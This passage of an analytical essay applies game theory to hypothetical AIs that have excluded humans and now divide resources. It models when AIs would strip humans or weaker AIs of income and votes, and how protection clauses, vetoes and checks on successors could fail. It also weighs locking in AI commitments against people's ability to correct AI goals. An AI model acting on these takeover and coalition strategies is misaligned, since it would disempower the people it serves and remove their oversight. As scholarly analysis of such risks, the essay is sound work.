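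Even fully rational parties may be unable to bind their future selves, and Assadi counts this among the main reasons they miss bargains that would benefit both.

### A promise from a rising power

Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), asks why rational states fight when war destroys things they could have shared. One of his answers is that states can fight even when they know each other's strength and motives perfectly, if one is growing stronger and cannot commit to keeping its later demands moderate.

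Suppose A and B have excluded the humans and now share 100 units in each of two periods. In the first period, B would have a 70 percent chance of winning a war. A then receives an upgrade, and in the second period A would have a 90 percent chance of winning. The winner takes everything from then on, and each side loses 10 units by fighting.

In the second period, B would gain 10 on average by resisting but also lose 10, so A can take all 100 without a fight. B foresees this in the first period. The table shows what each AI can expect over both periods.

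| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| B attacks in the first period | 50 | 130 |
| A gives B everything in the first period and takes everything in the second | 100 | 100 |
| A binding clause gives B 70 and A 30 in each period | 60 | 140 |

Without the clause, B attacks, because even all of the first period's income can't make up for losing the second period's. Both AIs would do better under the clause. But A would gain 70 by breaking it in the second period, so B accepts the clause only if it will still bind A after the upgrade.

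Fearon's full model has infinitely many periods. B attacks if δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)², where p₁ and p₂ are A's chances of winning a war before and after the shift, δ is the value of next period's income relative to this period's, and c is B's cost of fighting, measured in periods of total income. If δ is 0.9 and a war costs B one period's total income, B attacks even if A's chance of winning will rise only from 30 to 35 percent. This is because B's loss would be permanent, and A has just one period in which to compensate B for it.

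B attacks because it expects peace on bad terms, whether or not it expects A to attack later. Fearon thinks German leaders feared such a peace in 1914. A stronger Russia could have pressed its interests in the Balkans and destabilised Austria-Hungary, Germany's ally. Russian leaders might have liked to promise restraint, but nobody could have enforced the promise. Fearon thinks this fear made Germany more willing to risk war, but doubts that it caused the war by itself.

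Repeated dealings don't always solve the problem. The strategy Grim deters defection because the victim can retaliate in later rounds. Fearon describes two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than have a gunfight, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. A gunslinger killed this way couldn't retaliate, and neither could an AI whose rivals had taken all its computers.

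A rising power can sometimes avoid a war by giving away some of its new strength. In classical European diplomacy, states that gained territory were expected to let their rivals make compensating gains. A could give B the same upgrade, which may be easier than dividing a province. But the things that AIs bargain over can also shift power, as the humans' land and factories might. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands to the Soviet Union, partly because the Finns thought Stalin would use them to press for more. Powell (2006) argues that Fearon's cases of preventive war, surprise attack and strategic territory all involve the same basic mechanism.

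Humans are in B's position with respect to AIs in general. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models humans and an AI population that divide a stock of resources. Suppose AI makes resources ten times as productive in human hands, so humans need a tenth of the total to live as well as they did before AI. An AI that doesn't care about humans has reason to leave them more than that only if it would lose more than a tenth of its potential output when cooperation broke down, counting both the help humans would withdraw and any damage they could do. As the AI's output grows, the same amount of damage becomes a smaller share of it.

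The weakest AI reaches the same position as humans once its work is obsolete and it can no longer do much harm. Like them, it would do best to obtain a binding clause while others still need its work.

### When the next change blocks the first

Parties may refuse a change they would otherwise welcome if they expect it to lead to one they don't want. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin analyse this in *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs* (2012), where each decision also affects who will make the next one. In one of their examples, the elite and the middle class in an absolute monarchy would both prefer a constitutional monarchy. But that would give the middle class enough power to introduce democracy, which the elite likes least, so an elite that cares enough about the future keeps the absolute monarchy.

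In the model, an arrangement lasts if no group with the power to change it prefers another arrangement that would itself last. The following example applies this test to a protection clause that a majority can amend.

Three AIs and the humans have one vote each, with the humans voting as a single party. Each party receives 25 of the 100 units produced every year. A majority can remove a party, which then loses its vote and its income, and the rest share that income equally. If the three AIs removed the humans, each would get about 33. But the two stronger AIs could then outvote the weakest, remove it, and get 50 each. The removals would stop there, because neither of the last two could outvote the other.

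The weakest AI therefore votes to keep the humans, and the two stronger AIs can't reach a majority without it. The humans have the same reason not to help remove the weakest AI. All four parties stay, although each AI would gain from removing the humans if the removals stopped there.

Whether the weakest AI would help remove the humans depends on how far ahead it looks. It would get 250 over ten years by keeping them. If it helped remove them, it would get 33 a year for as long as it lasted, so it would have to last eight of the ten years to do better. A weak AI would join in if it expected a long delay before the next vote or cared mostly about the next few years.

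The fear of being removed next protects humans when there are three AIs with these votes, but not when there are four. Four AIs and the humans have five votes in total, and the AIs can remove the humans without any AI being removed afterwards. If three of the remaining four AIs removed the fourth, two of those three could then remove the third, so the AI that expected to be removed after the fourth would refuse to take part.

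### Three ways to amend a clause

A clause can also be unamendable, or amendable only by unanimous vote. The table compares the three designs for three AIs. Where a design allows voting, it covers the cases with and without a vote for humans.

| Who can amend the clause | Can the AIs drop the humans? | Does this endanger the weakest AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Only by leaving them out of the original text | No |
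| A majority, including the humans' vote | Yes, if all three AIs agree | Yes, so it refuses |
| A majority of the AIs | Yes | It is in danger either way |
| Everyone, including the humans | Only with the humans' consent | No, because it has a veto |
| All of the AIs | Yes, if all three agree | No, because it has a veto |

If nobody can amend the clause, its original text determines whom it protects. That text can leave humans out and still protect every member permanently. If it includes humans, the AIs can't drop them later, even if they all want to.

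Under majority rule, the weakest AI risks being removed, but this gives it a reason to defend humans only if they can vote. If only the AIs vote, the two stronger ones can remove the weakest whether or not the humans are still there, so it gains nothing by defending the humans. It would therefore have a selfish reason to want humans to have a vote. This could give humans influence even when they have no other power, provided that the AIs' programs are actually bound by the vote.

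Unanimity protects the weakest AI without giving it any reason to protect humans. If only the AIs vote, it can agree to drop the humans, take its share of their property, and still veto its own removal. It may also demand something from the other AIs in return for its consent. A human veto would let humans block this, but the AIs would have to grant it when they wrote the clause, or inherit it from laws humans had already written.

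The requirement for unanimity must also apply to changes in the amendment rule. Otherwise a majority could replace unanimity with majority rule and then remove whomever it liked. A veto is also useful only if it keeps binding the stronger AIs as they grow. Three AIs with powers of 5, 4 and 3 can hold one another in check, but if an upgrade raises the strongest to 7.5, it will be stronger than the other two combined. From then on, the weakest AI depends entirely on the strongest one's code, including the code of every later version.

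### Trusting a successor

An AI that intends to keep its promises may be unable to guarantee that its successor will keep them. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, study agents that approve the construction of similar agents, which approve similar agents in turn, like repeating tiles on a floor.

Löb's theorem, which allows two FairBots to cooperate, causes a problem here. Suppose A acts only when it has proved the action compatible with the clause, and wants to build a successor that follows the same rule.

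1. A can't list all the successor's future actions, so it needs a general proof that any action the successor proves to be compatible really is.
2. If the successor uses the same axioms as A, A has to prove that those axioms can be trusted on such questions.
3. By Löb's theorem, consistent axioms of this kind can't prove this about themselves in general.
4. A can prove it for a successor with weaker axioms. But if every generation does this, each one can prove less than the one before.

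A could avoid the problem by checking each of its successor's actions in advance, but then it would have little need for a more intelligent successor. *Embedded Agency* (2019) uses the term "Vingean reflection" for the ability to trust that a future self will pursue one's goals without predicting exactly what it will do. Trusting a future self without a reason is also dangerous. An AI that owes its partner compensation could leave the payment to tomorrow's version of itself, which could do the same, and the partner would never be paid.

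One reply is to restrict what an upgrade can change. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests letting the new agent think but not act. This could mean limiting which parts of its own code an AI may rewrite. A could then improve its reasoning freely while an unchanged component decided whether to allow each proposed action.

Another is to use agents that reason with probabilities, which don't face the same obstacle. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches proofs for "updateless" agents, which do what they would have wanted to commit to before learning their situation. For example, suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. An updateless agent pays on heads because a policy of paying earns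 $45 on average.

Such an agent might avoid Fearon's problem. In the two-period example, A expects 50 if B attacks and 60 under the clause, so before the upgrade it would have wanted to bind itself. If A is updateless, it keeps to the clause in the second period even though it could take everything. B still has to be able to tell that A is updateless. And A has this reason to keep its commitments only to parties whose earlier behaviour depended on what A would do later. That could include humans if A once needed their help and they gave it because they could foresee that A would keep its word, but not if they had been powerless from the start.

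Demski and colleagues prove that one type of updateless agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself, assuming its success depends only on how it behaves and not on how it is built. AIs that read each other's code may break this assumption. CliqueBot, for example, defects against a copy of itself with an extra blank line. The agent in this proof also chooses its entire policy in one calculation, so it doesn't have to trust a later self to work anything out. The proof for a more realistic type of agent also assumes that the agent's own decisions don't fail to coordinate with each other. These early results concern whether an agent would want to change itself, but its partners also need to know whether an upgrade has changed it by mistake.

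### Requiring successors to carry the clause

The AIs could agree that none of them may build or become a successor that lacks the clause. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers such a rule for a promise by the United States that its AIs will never help it trample other countries. An AI bound by the promise might design another that isn't, so the promise could allow it to work on AI development only in ways that keep the promise in force. The rule suits conditional commitments well, because members could refuse to cooperate with any AI whose successor had dropped the clause.

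Someone has to check whether each successor will keep the promise. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that no automatic check that always finishes can accept every improvement and reject every other update. Their proof constructs an update that runs the check on itself and is programmed to behave badly if accepted and well if rejected, so the check is wrong either way. The same reasoning rules out a perfect automatic check of whether an arbitrary successor will keep a promise.

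AIs could still be safe by rejecting every successor they weren't sure of, but they would turn down many good ones. They could also require successors to be written in a form that is easy to check, or test them for a limited time. However, Moser and colleagues construct a chain of updates in which each one scores better than the last on the limited test while its true performance gets worse. A promise could weaken this way even if every generation passed the test.

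Small errors add up as well. If each upgrade independently has a 99 percent chance of preserving the clause, the clause has a 37 percent chance of surviving 100 upgrades. At 99.9 percent per upgrade, that chance rises to 90 percent. An AI that upgraded itself every week would reach 100 upgrades in about two years.

Competition can make this worse, because an AI that drops the clause protecting humans may gain more resources and make more copies of itself. In Mohseni's model, when AIs that keep more resources spread faster, those aligned with humans last only while others reliably penalise the misaligned ones. Members have a direct interest in punishing those who drop a clause that protects AIs, but much less interest in defending one that protects humans.

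The weakest AI has some reason to worry about the exclusion of humans, because a clause may weaken over time. If it sees the other AIs drop humans from a clause that was supposed to bind every successor, it learns that such clauses can fail. It doesn't learn this if the clause never covered humans.

### The cost of rigidity

The more firmly a clause binds, the worse it works in cases its drafters didn't foresee. Suppose a protected AI starts building a weapon that could destroy all the others. If the rule against attacking members can't be amended, the others can't attack the AI to stop it. If amendments require unanimous consent, that AI can veto any change to the rule.

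The obvious remedy is an exit for emergencies, but a strong AI could also use it to stop protecting a weak one. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance of an emergency in which the weak AI would lose 400 units if the clause stayed in force. An exit then saves the weak AI 20 units on average. If it would lose 100 units without protection, it should accept the exit only if the chance of abuse is below 20 percent.

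More exits mean more opportunities for abuse. If ten exits each have an independent 3 percent chance of being abused, there is a 26 percent chance that at least one will be. Friedman's farmer refuses even a small tribute for a similar reason. A clause that lists every exit in advance prevents an endless series of them, but it can't cover emergencies that nobody has thought of.

An independent arbiter could decide whether an emergency is real, as long as the strongest AI doesn't control it. The AIs could also make some changes harder than others. *Governable Individuals* (2026) proposes a design in which robots that keep learning can change their skills freely but can gain authority only through signed, recorded steps. It cites existing systems that narrow an AI agent's permissions automatically but require human approval to expand them. Similarly, a protection clause could let a simple majority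 add a protected party but require a unanimous vote to remove one. This would protect the weakest AI from gradual exclusion and let the AIs later admit humans they had originally left out.

If a clause excluding humans could not be changed, it would keep excluding them even if most AIs came to regret it. *Demonstrating Restraint* warns that the technology for keeping an AI's behaviour the same indefinitely could also lock in badly chosen or malicious principles. It would also suppress people's ability to modify an AI's goals, which many researchers consider necessary for preventing accidents. Humans who wanted AIs to give them lasting protection would therefore have to decide how much of their power to correct those AIs to give up.
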